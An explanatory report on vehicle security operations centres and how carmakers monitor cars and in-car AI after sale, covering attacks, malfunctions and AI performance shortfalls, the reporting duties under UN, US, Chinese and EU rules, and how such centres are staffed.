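# Vehicle security operations centres and the monitoring of AI in cars after sale

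## What a vehicle security operations centre is and what AI it might watch

A vehicle security operations centre (VSOC) is a team, with its tools and procedures, that monitors a carmaker's vehicles and the cloud services behind them for attacks and responds to any it finds. Carmakers and their suppliers began planning such centres in the late 2010s, after researchers showed that attackers could reach a car's controls through its internet connection. Cars have since gained software that steers and brakes, cameras that check whether the driver is awake, and conversational assistants. All of these can fail without an attack, and the carmaker then needs another way to detect the failure.

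### The car as a network

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), each running a function such as braking, the door locks or the display. Cars with the older, distributed design have 40 to 100 of them, according to *A Comparative Study of Automotive Electrical/Electronic (E/E) Architectures* (Erdogan and Sariaydin, 2025). Current cars have up to 150, according to *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring* (Grimm, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. That figure includes the larger general-purpose computers that are taking over work from the small ones.

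Engineers commonly group ECUs into domains, such as chassis, body and lighting, or infotainment. The ECUs in a domain exchange messages over their own network, often a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. CAN is a shared-cable design from the 1980s with no built-in protection against forged messages. Vemuri of the chipmaker Texas Instruments explains that a gateway connects the domains. Hitachi's *Connected Car Technologies and Services to Realize Comfortable Transportation Society* describes a design in which the gateway also checks the traffic for unauthorised access.

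A car connects to the outside world mainly through its telematics unit, which contains a mobile-phone modem. The car uses this unit to send telemetry (data about its own state and behaviour) to the maker's servers, and to receive commands and over-the-air (OTA) updates, which deliver new software by radio without a workshop visit. More than 50 components of a Mercedes S-Class can be updated this way, according to Grimm. Phone apps typically use the same route. When an owner taps "unlock", the request goes to the carmaker's server, which sends the command to the car. Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, the charging socket and the diagnostic port under the dashboard are other ways into the car's systems.

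An intruder who gets into one of those servers may be able to reach a whole fleet. Grimm cites figures from Upstream, a company that sells VSOC software. Upstream counted 60 published automotive security incidents in 2018 and 295 in 2023. About 80% of the 2023 incidents were long-range remote attacks, and the most common way in, at 43%, was through telematics and application servers. Upstream benefits if the numbers look alarming, and more incidents become public when more people look for them. Still, the share that involves servers explains why a VSOC monitors the cloud as well as the cars.

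### Why carmakers wanted a separate centre

Large organisations had run security operations centres (SOCs) for their office computers long before anyone proposed one for cars. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC* defines a SOC as a combination of people, processes and technology, run by a team of security professionals from a central location. David S describes the routine in *To SOC or not to SOC*, a 2023 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A central security information and event management (SIEM) tool collects logs from computers and network devices, compares entries from different sources and checks them against rules. It then issues alerts for analysts to sort. For example, a single failed login means little, but several hundred from one address followed by a success would be worth investigating.

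The 2015 hacking of a Jeep Cherokee made carmakers take the problem seriously. The researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of the car over its mobile connection while a journalist was driving it. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw, and TechRadar's *Car makers want to stop hacks in their tracks* reported that two industry associations were setting up a centre to share information about threats. Grimm quotes an estimate that the affair cost 600 million dollars.

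Several groups then arrived at much the same idea within a short time. Grimm cites a 2018 design by T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's business-customer arm. In March 2019 Deutsche Telekom's press release *Telekom initiative* (2019) proposed a cyber defence centre for cars. A month later Upstream said in *3 Approaches to Building a Vehicle Security Operations Center* (2019) that it had coined the term "VSOC" and that others preferred "car SOC" or "automotive SOC". In November engineers from the German firm IAV presented a paper called "Establishing an Automotive Cyber Defense Center" at a conference in Stuttgart, according to their research project, SecVI (2019). Researchers kept the name "automotive cyber defence centre", but the industry's term, "VSOC", spread more widely.

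The case for a separate centre rests on differences that Upstream listed in that same post. A large company may have up to 500,000 computers and other devices to protect. A large carmaker builds millions of cars a year, and each stays on the road for about ten years, so a maker of five million a year would have some 50 million to monitor. An attack on an office network costs data and money, whereas an attack on a car can injure people. Ownership differs too: a company's IT staff can take over any machine they manage, while a carmaker does not own the cars it has sold and cannot simply quarantine one. (The post later lists quarantine among the steps a VSOC's procedures should include, so the obstacle is better understood as one of consent and safety than of technology.)

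Researchers with no product to sell have reached a similar view to Upstream, which was selling one. *From SOC to VSOC* (2023), from the Technical University of Ingolstadt, compared the two kinds of centre on their coverage, staff, technology and governance, and concluded that most methods and tools of an office SOC do not transfer directly to a VSOC. *Vehicle Security Operations Center for Cooperative, Connected and Automated Mobility* (Mayer, Volkersdorfer and colleagues, 2024), from the same university, adds physical tampering, long supply chains and attacks such as faked satellite-navigation signals. It also notes that the main international regulation, UN Regulation 155, obliges carmakers to monitor their vehicles but does not explicitly demand a VSOC, so they can organise the work in different ways.

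*From ECU to VSOC* (Yekta, Loza and colleagues, 2025) explains that a car has too little storage, computing time and radio capacity to record and send everything. Engineers therefore choose in advance which security events the car will log. These are records that something relevant to security has happened, such as a rejected request to an ECU. The VSOC gathers them from the fleet and compares them with other information, including maintenance records and reports on current threats. Some centres also look for fraud. The security company VicOne gives the examples of owners winding back the odometer or unlocking features they have not paid for.

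A VSOC also responds slowly compared with a car's own systems. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (Häckel, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype built from a Seat Ateca and connected to a cyber defence centre in the cloud. The car's own systems countered an attack in about 0.3 seconds, while countering one through the cloud took between 2.2 and 2.7 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 70 to 90 metres in the time the cloud response took, and that response was automatic, without an analyst. A VSOC can therefore use one incident to protect other cars, but it will rarely prevent the sudden braking or swerve that first alerts it to a problem.

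### The AI in the car

*Driving software* ranges from assistance to full automation, which the engineering body SAE International divides into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the software helps with steering or speed and the human remains responsible. From level 3 upwards, responsibility passes increasingly to the system. The models that interpret camera and radar data run in the car, in Hitachi's design on an ECU dedicated to automated driving, because the car cannot wait for a mobile signal before deciding to brake. The cloud supports them with maps and software updates, and some designs provide more outside help. For example, *Enabling automated driving by ICT infrastructure* (Buchholz, Strohbeck and colleagues, 2020) describes a European project in which roadside sensors and nearby servers send cars a picture of the traffic around them. That architecture had its own function for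 "cyber security supervision", which suggests that the idea of central monitoring was not confined to carmakers.

*Driver and cabin monitoring* uses a camera aimed at the driver's face to estimate where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are closing. Other sensors may detect a child left on the back seat. These models also normally run in the car, because a drowsy driver has to be warned at once and few people would want continuous video of their face sent to a server.

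*Voice assistants* built on language models usually run partly in the car and partly on servers. A small program in the car picks up the wake word and carries out simple commands, such as opening a window. The car sends longer questions over the radio link to a large language model on servers, which often belong to a technology company rather than the carmaker. Some assistants also have a smaller language model in the car for when there is no signal.

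Where a model runs affects what anyone can learn about its failures and how they can be corrected. The operator of a cloud model can log requests on its server, subject to privacy law, and can change the model for every car at once. If the model runs in the car, the maker learns only what the car is set up to record and send, and has to send corrections as updates. Grimm notes that owners can refuse or postpone these updates.

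### Three causes behind one symptom

An *attack* is a deliberate attempt to gain access to a system, alter it or stop it from working. The standard example is the attack on the Jeep Cherokee.

In a *malfunction*, something unintentionally breaks or runs wrongly. For example, a fault in an ECU's memory might corrupt the distance reading that a radar unit sends to the brakes. Engineers call protection against such faults functional safety, and have practised it for much longer than vehicle cybersecurity. According to Grimm, functional safety protects the surroundings from the vehicle, while cybersecurity protects the vehicle from its surroundings.

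A *performance insufficiency* is a failure in which the AI is not good enough for the situation, even though nothing is broken or hacked. For example, a driver-monitoring camera may work as designed and still miss closed eyes behind dark glasses. Engineers use the term "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, for keeping this risk acceptably low.

Suppose a car brakes hard on a clear, dry motorway for no visible reason. An attacker might have fed it false information. In the prototype that Häckel and colleagues built, controls on the internal network blocked most unauthorised traffic but could not stop forged data that arrived by a permitted route, and the researchers expected future automated cars to take detailed maps from online services over such a route. Alternatively, a damaged radar might be reporting an obstacle that is not there, or every part might be working and the software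 might have mistaken the shadow of a bridge for a stationary lorry. Basic telemetry would not distinguish these causes, because speed and brake pressure follow much the same curve in each case.

The three kinds of failure differ in the evidence they leave. An attack may trigger a security event, but only if the attacker trips one of the checks chosen in advance. A malfunction often leaves a fault code, because cars have watchdog circuits and error-detecting codes designed to catch it. An insufficiency may leave no security event or fault code, because every component has worked to its specification and there is no error to log. Finding it requires a record of what the software perceived or a pattern of similar braking across many cars.

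The categories also overlap. An attacker can exploit an insufficiency deliberately, for instance by altering a road sign so that the software misreads it. Grimm's catalogue of attack techniques includes this kind of deception. The traces listed for detecting it include the car's own measurements but not network traffic, which most intrusion detection monitors. Even an ordinary VSOC signal can be ambiguous. In Upstream's example, a car stops sending its usual updates, which might indicate an attack or a malfunction.

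### Who sees the other two

A centre built to find attackers is best placed to notice attacks, which leaves open who would notice malfunctions and insufficiencies, and who would work out which of the three caused a given case of braking. Grimm suggests a joint monitoring system that would first detect insecure or unsafe behaviour without assuming a cause, then attribute it to an attack, a fault or an insufficiency. Grimm presents this as future work and calls the area "currently underexplored"; the prototype in the thesis dealt with security.

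The wider task is *post-deployment assurance*: continuing to gather evidence, after sale, that a system is still acceptably safe and secure, and acting when it is not. Several teams share it, though not every company has all of them or uses these names:

- The VSOC monitors cars and cloud services for attacks and starts the response.
- The product security incident response team (PSIRT) investigates vulnerabilities and incidents in the company's products, including those that outside researchers report, and coordinates the fix.
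- Field-safety engineers study crashes, complaints, warranty claims and driving data for signs of a safety defect, and help to decide whether the company must recall cars.
- Remote-operations staff, found mainly at companies that run driverless fleets, help individual cars that are stuck or unsure how to proceed, and so may be the first people to see the driving software fail.

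## What the rules require carmakers to monitor and report after sale

Regulators have written separate rules for cyberattacks and for driving software that performs badly, and some of the most detailed texts are voluntary standards. A carmaker's duties also depend on where it sells its cars. In the EU and Japan, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale (type approval) and can later withdraw that approval. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator mostly acts after a problem appears.

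### Attacks

The main rule on attacks is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe. The regulation requires a carmaker to get a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for handling the risk of attack, and then an approval for each vehicle type. Both depend partly on what the carmaker does after sale.

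To get the certificate, a carmaker must have processes to "monitor for, detect and respond to cyber-attacks, cyber threats and vulnerabilities". The monitoring must be continual and include cars after their first registration. The maker must also be able to find attacks "from vehicle data and vehicle logs". The cheapest approach, only reading reports of newly published flaws and guarding its own servers, would therefore not comply. The same paragraph protects the privacy of owners and drivers, "particularly with respect to consent", but does not specify how a maker should monitor the car of an owner who refuses.

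For a vehicle type to be approved, the car must detect and prevent attacks and support the maker's monitoring. It must also have "data forensic capability to enable analysis of attempted or successful cyber-attacks". In practice, the car has to keep records good enough for someone to reconstruct an attack, even a failed one. This is one reason why engineers make a decision with legal consequences when they choose which security events to log, years before the car is sold.

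The management system must cover the "post-production phase", which ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation. If a maker stops building a model in 2030 and a few thousand are still running in 2050, the system must still cover that model.

The reporting requirements are much less demanding than those for monitoring. The maker must report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority, or to the technical service that tests for it, "at least once a year, or more frequently if relevant". The report must include relevant information on new attacks and confirm that the car's protections still work. If the authority finds the report or the response inadequate, it can withdraw the certificate, and the maker may then lose its vehicle approvals too. But the regulation sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a particular attack, and it requires the maker to deal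 with threats only "within a reasonable timeframe".

A maker can hold its certificate from one country and its vehicle approvals from another, which complicates which authority should receive which reports. A 2026 proposal would require a single authority to issue both. Three industry associations objected in September that this would mean double or triple approvals of the same management system, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules.

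As Mayer and colleagues noted, Regulation 155 does not require a VSOC, so a vendor that presents one as a requirement is selling one way of meeting the rule. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, describes the regulation as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*: the maker submits its management system for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. Still, a company with millions of cars would struggle to analyse their logs continually without something like a VSOC.

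Regulation 155 covers AI only where someone attacks it. UNECE defines risk as the potential that a threat "will exploit vulnerabilities of a vehicle". If someone alters a road sign so that a car's camera misreads it, the carmaker can treat this as an attack under the regulation. A VSOC set up purely to comply with the regulation has no duty to look for cases where the camera misreads a faded sign, because nobody has exploited a vulnerability.

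*ISO/SAE 21434* is the industry's standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. Regulation 155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's assessors should know, but carmakers commonly use it to organise the work the regulation requires. Its monitoring clause requires a company to choose its sources of security information, define triggers for deciding which items need attention, and sort the information it receives. Later clauses cover evaluating events and analysing vulnerabilities. For each incident, the company must write a response plan covering remedies, communication, responsibilities and the criteria for closing the case. The standard sets no deadline for reporting to a government and lets the company decide how to organise its team.

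China's GB 44495-2024 is a mandatory national standard that has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its management requirements closely follow those of Regulation 155. Carmakers must begin continual monitoring no later than registration, analyse vehicle data and logs, and respond within a reasonable time. The standard also sets technical requirements and tests for the car itself. Like Regulation 155, it does not require a VSOC by name. China's separate 2021 rules on security flaws in network products set a firmer deadline, giving makers two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry.

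The EU sets a similarly short deadline for many products used with cars, such as home chargers. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) deals with the boundary between ISO/SAE 21434 and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. The Act covers these products but exempts cars that fall under the EU's type-approval rules. Since September 2026, makers of the covered products have had 24 hours to give a first warning after they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw. A company that sells both a car and a charger may therefore have to report an exploited flaw in the charger within a day, but have up to a year to report one in the car.

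### Driving software that fails without an attack

*ISO 21448*, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), is one of two voluntary standards that deal most directly with performance insufficiencies. Its clause on the operation phase has the maker set up a field-monitoring process to look for unforeseen hazards and for changes in the world that undermine the maker's assumptions. For example, engineers may have validated a pedestrian detector before electric scooters became common. If the evidence suggests that the risk is no longer acceptable, the maker has to evaluate it and act.

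*ISO/PAS 8800*, published in December 2024, applies the same thinking to machine-learned components. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a less formal document than a full ISO standard.) Its clause on measures during operation covers monitoring an AI component's performance in the field and using the findings to keep the safety argument up to date. Both documents describe good practice, which a court or an approval authority may take into account, but neither requires reports to a government.

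The first binding rule in this area, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. An authority must assess whether such a system is free of unreasonable risk "under non-fault and fault conditions". Non-fault conditions include performance insufficiencies, such as a system misjudging a shadow when all its parts are working properly. For attacks and updates, the approval form only has spaces for the numbers of the separate cybersecurity and software-update approvals.

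The regulation makes monitoring by the carmaker after sale a main part of the assessment, alongside an audit and physical tests. UNECE explains that these methods together compensate for driving situations that nobody assessed directly. The most serious category of event, a "safety-critical occurrence", is a collision with the system switched on in which at least one person needs medical assistance, or in which airbags or comparable single-use protection deploy. "On" includes stand-by, so a crash can count even if the system was not steering at the time.

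This definition covers a narrow set of outcomes, whatever their cause. It applies whether a hacker, a broken radar or a weak AI model led to the crash. But if a car repeatedly brakes hard for a bridge shadow and is never hit from behind, none of those events is a safety-critical occurrence. The regulation's wider term, "occurrence", covers any safety-related event or incident with an equipped car, so a carmaker's monitoring can extend to such cases.

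Regulation 171 also requires the system to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both, and to stop the car if the driver ignores its warnings. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered. A carmaker that counted only missed warnings would not see this limitation in its data.

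*Automated driving.* The UN has written a new rule, Regulation 185, for level 3 and above, where the system drives and the human may look away. In early December 2026 it was still legally a draft. The UN's vehicle-rules forum, known as WP.29, adopted it on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the text to the countries that are party to the underlying agreement and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the rule takes effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

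Regulation 185 depends more on evidence from the road than older vehicle rules do. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the regulation relies more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at Covington. In-service monitoring should show the authority if the safety case is wrong about how the car performs in traffic.

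Makers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences", in the words of Connected Automated Driving. Annex 3 of the regulation lists these occurrences, which include more than crashes. For example, a maker must report a car that fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when it needs to. This is the UN's term for what engineers usually call a minimal-risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated car tries to reach when it cannot continue safely.

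In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the entry does not require a report if the car reaches the stopped state but chooses an unsafe place, or if it comes into conflict with other traffic on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A robotaxi that stops across the exit of a fire station may therefore not have to be reported under that entry. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the experts discussed the problem again in July and deferred part of it to their next phase of work, namely cases in which the stopping place may have contributed to a collision.

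The rules require short-term reports on individual occurrences and periodic reports on performance over time. By late April the drafting group had settled its guidance on templates for both, and on safety performance indicators, which are measured rates with thresholds that test a claim in the safety case. It was still working on how carmakers should recognise and measure driving outside the conditions the system was designed for, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports. WP.29 is due to adopt the full guidance in March 2027. The regulation could therefore be in force for about two months before authorities have an agreed interpretation of it.

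The second phase of the work begins in The Hague in December 2026, and two of the papers submitted beforehand concern AI directly. Japan warned that end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision, make it hard to reproduce a failure or find its root cause after an accident. A carmaker can therefore meet every reporting deadline and still be unable to explain the failure it is reporting. The Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" alongside the existing ones for cybersecurity, safety and updates. It would cover training data, testing and operational monitoring. Neither paper binds carmakers, but the Dutch proposal suggests that at least one government thinks the existing systems are incomplete.

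Some countries will not apply Regulation 185 itself. The UN has prepared a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech describes such texts as non-binding templates. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country is expected to start the process of adopting one into its own law, but can decline and give its reasons in writing. The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission requires their makers to have a safety management system and to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

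*The US crash-reporting order.* The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving, but it has the clearest deadline. NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, issued a standing order in 2021 that obliges named companies to report certain crashes, and it has since amended the order three times. In its current form, as NHTSA describes it in a 2026 filing, the order covers crashes in which an automated driving system or a level 2 assistance system was in use at the time or within the 30 seconds before. The company has five days from the moment it receives notice of the crash if any of these happened:

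- a person died or went to hospital for treatment;
- the crash involved a blow to a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist;
- an airbag deployed.

The 30-second window matters because assistance systems often hand back control, or the driver takes it, just before an impact. Without the window, a company could attribute many of those crashes to ordinary human driving. The five-day period starts only when the company receives notice. A maker whose cars send crash data automatically will usually learn of a crash sooner than one that relies on complaints and lawsuits, so it may appear to have more crashes simply because it has better telemetry.

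Companies also misclassified some systems under earlier versions of the order, reporting level 2 systems as automated driving systems or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the data. The latest amendment eased the reporting requirements to focus on the most safety-critical crashes, so counts from before the change are a poor baseline for counts after it.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on data monitoring and reporting, and on continuous safety monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The agency is taking comments until July 2027, so the guidance will not fill gaps soon.

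*China.* China's industry ministry published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. In January, a Chinese representative told UN experts that the rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. For the far more common level 2 systems, the main step was a joint notice from the industry ministry and the market regulator in February 2025. The notice tightened control over assisted driving and the updates that change it.

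### Software updates

Carmakers often fix failures found under any of these rules with new software, which is covered by UN Regulation 156. It requires a maker to have a software update management system, which an authority audits much as it does the cybersecurity management system. Before releasing an update, the maker must work out whether the change affects anything an authority has approved and, if so, go back to that authority. The maker must also tell the owner about the update, and if an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

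Carmakers give approved software an identification number. UNECE Regulation 171 includes one so that an authority can tell which version of a driver-assistance system it approved and which cars can receive an update. The number also helps in investigations. If one version of the software causes hard braking and the previous one did not, engineers can start by looking at what changed between them.

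According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UN discussion paper, AI in regulated safety systems does not keep learning on the road. A retrained model counts as a new version of the system, which engineers must validate, verify and assess again before they send it out under Regulation 156. A maker that finds its cars braking for bridge shadows therefore cannot send them a retrained model until those checks are complete. Regulation 156 does not itself oblige a maker to look for failures. The UN notified countries of proposed amendments on 12 June 2026, according to the references in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*.

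China regulates updates more directly. GB 44496-2024, the counterpart of Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Under the February 2025 notice, a maker must also file each over-the-air update with the authorities before sending it out. If the update removes a safety defect, the maker must treat it as a recall. The authorities therefore see every change to driving software, including changes that follow a failure that no reporting rule covers.

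### The EU AI Act and the cabin

The EU's AI Act leaves most rules on AI in cars to type approval. Under the Act, providers of "high-risk" systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle would qualify as high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts products under certain older laws, including the EU's vehicle-approval regulations, from nearly all of those duties. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Until it does so, the AI Act does not require a carmaker to report a failure of its automatic braking.

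The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU's legislators took up in 2026, mainly concern when the high-risk duties begin. They matter little for driving software, because most of those duties never applied to it directly.

A cabin assistant that only answers questions and changes the music is neither a safety component nor high-risk, so the exemption does not cover it and the Act's lighter rules apply. People must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The company that developed the underlying language model has separate duties, which for the most capable models include reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act does not require the carmaker that built the assistant around the model to report problems to anyone, even if the assistant gives a driver wrong advice about a warning light.

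A carmaker could take on monitoring and incident-reporting duties under the EU AI Act by adding a feature that it regards as a minor improvement. The Act does not count detecting fatigue as emotion recognition, so a camera that looks for drowsiness stays outside that category. An assistant that infers from a driver's voice that they are angry may fall within it. Emotion recognition is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which the vehicle exemption does not cover.

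### How the duties compare

The table lists the main duties as they stood in early December 2026. "Both" means that the duty applies whatever the cause.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Attacks, AI failures or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Results of monitoring, including new attacks | At least once a year | Approval authority or technical service | Attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (voluntary) | Security information that meets the company's own triggers | None fixed | The company itself | Attacks |
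| GB 44495-2024 (China) | Attacks, threats and vulnerabilities | Response in a reasonable time; two days to report a flaw under separate rules | Industry ministry, for flaws | Attacks |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Field evidence that the risk may be unacceptable | None fixed | The company itself | AI failures |
| UN Regulation 171 (level 2) | Collision with the system on and an injury or airbag deployment | Notice of such collisions, plus periodic reports | Approval authority | Both |
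| UN Regulation 185 (level 3 and above; not yet in force) | Critical and significant occurrences | Short-term and periodic reports | Approval authority | Both |
| US crash-reporting order | Crash with death, hospital treatment, a vulnerable road user struck or an airbag deployed | Five days from notice | NHTSA | Both |
| UN Regulation 156 | Update that affects approved systems | Before release | Approval authority | Both, as a remedy |
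| China's February 2025 notice | Any over-the-air update | Before release | Industry ministry and market regulator | Both, as a remedy |
| EU AI Act, ordinary cabin assistant | No incident trigger for the carmaker | None | None | Neither |

The largest gap concerns level 2 cars that perform badly without hurting anyone. If a popular model brakes for bridge shadows several hundred times a month and following drivers always manage to stop, Regulation 155 does not apply, because nobody has attacked the car. No collision has occurred that would trigger the US order or count as safety-critical under Regulation 171, and Regulation 185 covers only higher levels of automation. A maker that follows ISO 21448 should notice the pattern, but the standard does not oblige it to tell a regulator. General defect law applies eventually. In the United States, a maker must report a safety defect within five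 working days of determining that one exists, so the timing of the report depends largely on how hard the maker looks for defects.

A crash that injures someone can fall under both safety and security reporting rules. If an automated car injures a cyclist in the United States, the company has five days to report the crash, whatever caused it. Its VSOC may need longer to rule out an attack. If it finds one, and the vehicle type is approved in Europe, the event also belongs in the company's next annual report to a European authority. Field-safety engineers would normally prepare the first report and security staff the second, so the two teams need to compare evidence before either knows whether an attack caused the crash.

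## How carmakers set up and staff a centre

The rules leave it to each carmaker that wants a VSOC to decide what the centre will monitor, who will run it, when analysts will be on duty, and how it will work with the team that protects the company's office computers.

### What the centre covers

The narrowest centres monitor only the cars. This limits the amount of data, but the centre misses attacks in which the car works as it should. If a thief steals an owner's app password and unlocks the car, the car receives a valid command from the carmaker's own server. Only the app's login records would show that the request came from an unfamiliar phone.

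A centre can also monitor only the cloud. The maker can set this up quickly because it needs no new software in the cars, and it works for models already on the road. Cheng warns in *Why Today's VSOC Platforms Fall Short in Providing Sufficient Protection* that such a centre may miss what happens inside the vehicle. Cheng works for VicOne, which sells security products, but the technical point is sound, because someone who plugs a device into the diagnostic port leaves no trace on a server unless the car reports it.

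Most published designs combine data from inside and outside the car. Upstream lists the sources a centre should take in: telemetry and commands, OTA updates, phone apps, car-sharing services and the car's security sensors. Mayer and colleagues also recommend going beyond in-car data, and their design gives all participants a common interface for sending data to the centre. Using many sources makes monitoring more complex, because each has its own format and its own pattern of normal behaviour. For example, ten drivers in a week would be suspicious for a private car but normal for a shared one.

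Adding home chargers widens a centre's scope further. The centre then needs someone available at weekends, because the EU sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting exploited flaws in chargers. *Inside the vSOC*, a blog post by the supplier MulticoreWare, names charging equipment and AI as new areas of risk. It describes AI as a source of vulnerabilities, which is the usual view in the industry.

### Who runs it

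According to Upstream's 2019 post, a carmaker can extend its existing IT security centre, build a new one for vehicles, or pay a security company to do the work.

Extending the IT centre is the easiest way to begin, because the company already has analysts, shifts and a SIEM tool. But the analysts are used to servers and laptops, so they would need new software and procedures, and would have to learn a good deal about particular cars. For example, some models send data continuously while others store it and send it in batches, so an hour without data could be a warning sign in one model and normal in another.

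A carmaker that builds a new centre can hire people with the knowledge it needs and keep that knowledge in the company, but this takes longer and costs more. Upstream suggested that a carmaker could recover some of the money by selling the service to other carmakers.

Outsourcing gives carmakers quick access to trained staff. *Incident response*, part of AWS's guidance for connected vehicles, lists a lack of expertise in vehicle incidents among the major gaps AWS has observed. It advises companies to train or outsource staff to handle incidents at several levels of severity, and mentions outsourcing the VSOC to an AWS partner as an option. AWS benefits from that advice, but a shortage of people who understand both intrusions and vehicle systems such as brake controllers is plausible.

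Other suppliers promote outsourcing more bluntly. WirelessCar's *Why OEMs should invest in connected vehicle services with VSOC capabilities* promises carmakers that they can concentrate on innovation without having to manage these complex systems in-house. Upstream's *Vehicle Security Operations Center (vSOC)* advertises a managed service that protects "tens of millions of vehicles and devices". This is a marketing figure, and it combines vehicles with devices, so the number of cars covered is unclear.

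*Challenges towards Building an effective Cyber Security Operations Centre* (2022), which deals with ordinary IT centres, reports that most companies now use a hybrid model. Typically, a supplier does the continuous monitoring and the client keeps control of incidents, escalation and decisions, because the client owns the risk. This division also suits carmakers, because the carmaker holds the certificate under UN Regulation 155 and has to answer to the authority even if a supplier does the monitoring.

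However, the hybrid requires a handover during an incident. If the supplier's analyst spots a problem at 3 a.m., someone at the carmaker may have to decide whether to switch off a remote service for 200,000 owners. Unless someone with that authority is on call, the supplier's overnight monitoring achieves very little. A similar gap between monitoring and response can occur within one company. According to VicOne's *Simplifying Security Collaboration*, many carmakers set up a separate VSOC team that only monitors, then find that they have no clear next step when an alert needs investigation. VicOne wrote this to promote a partnership that fills the gap.

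### Covering the clock

A centre open only during office hours covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Upstream argues that a VSOC needs its full strength day and night, because some of the maker's cars are always on the road. Upstream sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right that cars are driven at all hours.

Filling one post around the clock takes more people than it may seem:

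1. One post needs 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that is 4.2 people.
2. People take holidays, fall ill and go on training courses. If each is away for six weeks a year, the average falls to about 35.4 hours a week, and the post needs 4.75 people. The company has to hire five.
3. If each shift overlaps with the next by half an hour, so that analysts can hand over open cases, the requirement rises to just over five. A team of five then has no slack, and one resignation leaves a hole in the rota.

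One person cannot investigate a serious alert and keep watching for others, so a large centre would need at least two on duty at all times, which takes about ten people. If the company also wants an experienced investigator on call every night, with nobody on call more than one week in five, it needs five investigators as well. That makes about fifteen people, not counting a manager or anyone to maintain the software.

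Global companies sometimes avoid night work by handing over monitoring between offices on different continents ("follow the sun"). The total hours to cover stay the same, but three offices that each cover eight hours a day need 1.6 people each, rounded up to two, so the total staff rises from five to six. Analysts sleep at night and probably make fewer mistakes. However, staff on one continent need access to data about drivers on another, which privacy law may restrict.

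A cheaper option is to leave night monitoring to software that pages someone when an alert passes a threshold. This works if the threshold is set well, but staff will not look at an attack that produces only weak signals until morning.

Much of the appeal of outsourcing is that carmakers share this cost. If two analysts on duty at a supplier watch the fleets of five carmakers, each carmaker pays a fifth of the ten salaries. The arrangement works least well when several customers have the same problem at once, which is quite likely because many carmakers buy the same parts. A flaw in a widely used telematics unit could require the same two analysts to help all five carmakers on the same night.

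### Analysts and their IT colleagues

Security centres commonly divide analysts into tiers. The first tier checks new alerts and dismisses the obvious false ones. The second investigates the rest, and the third handles the hardest cases and searches for attacks that triggered no alert. This lets a company reserve its few experts for the cases that need them. But the least experienced analysts often make the first judgement, and an alert they wrongly close may never reach an expert.

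Even first-tier analysts in a VSOC need some vehicle knowledge. Mayer and colleagues measure a centre partly by its analysts' domain knowledge and bias. Bias is a particular risk when a failure may have nothing to do with an attack. An analyst trained to find intruders may mistake a faulty sensor for an attack, or may close the case as "not security" and tell nobody else. Mayer and colleagues also add a forensic function, since they expect vehicle incidents to end in legal action more often. This function must be able to produce evidence fit for court, a skill few junior analysts will have.

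Software can take over some routine work. Geely Automobile's *Environmental Social and Governance Report 2025* describes automated playbooks that respond to some attacks within seconds. But people usually make the final decisions in a VSOC. Mayer and colleagues accept an interface that is too slow for real-time use because, in their design, humans verify decisions and actions anyway.

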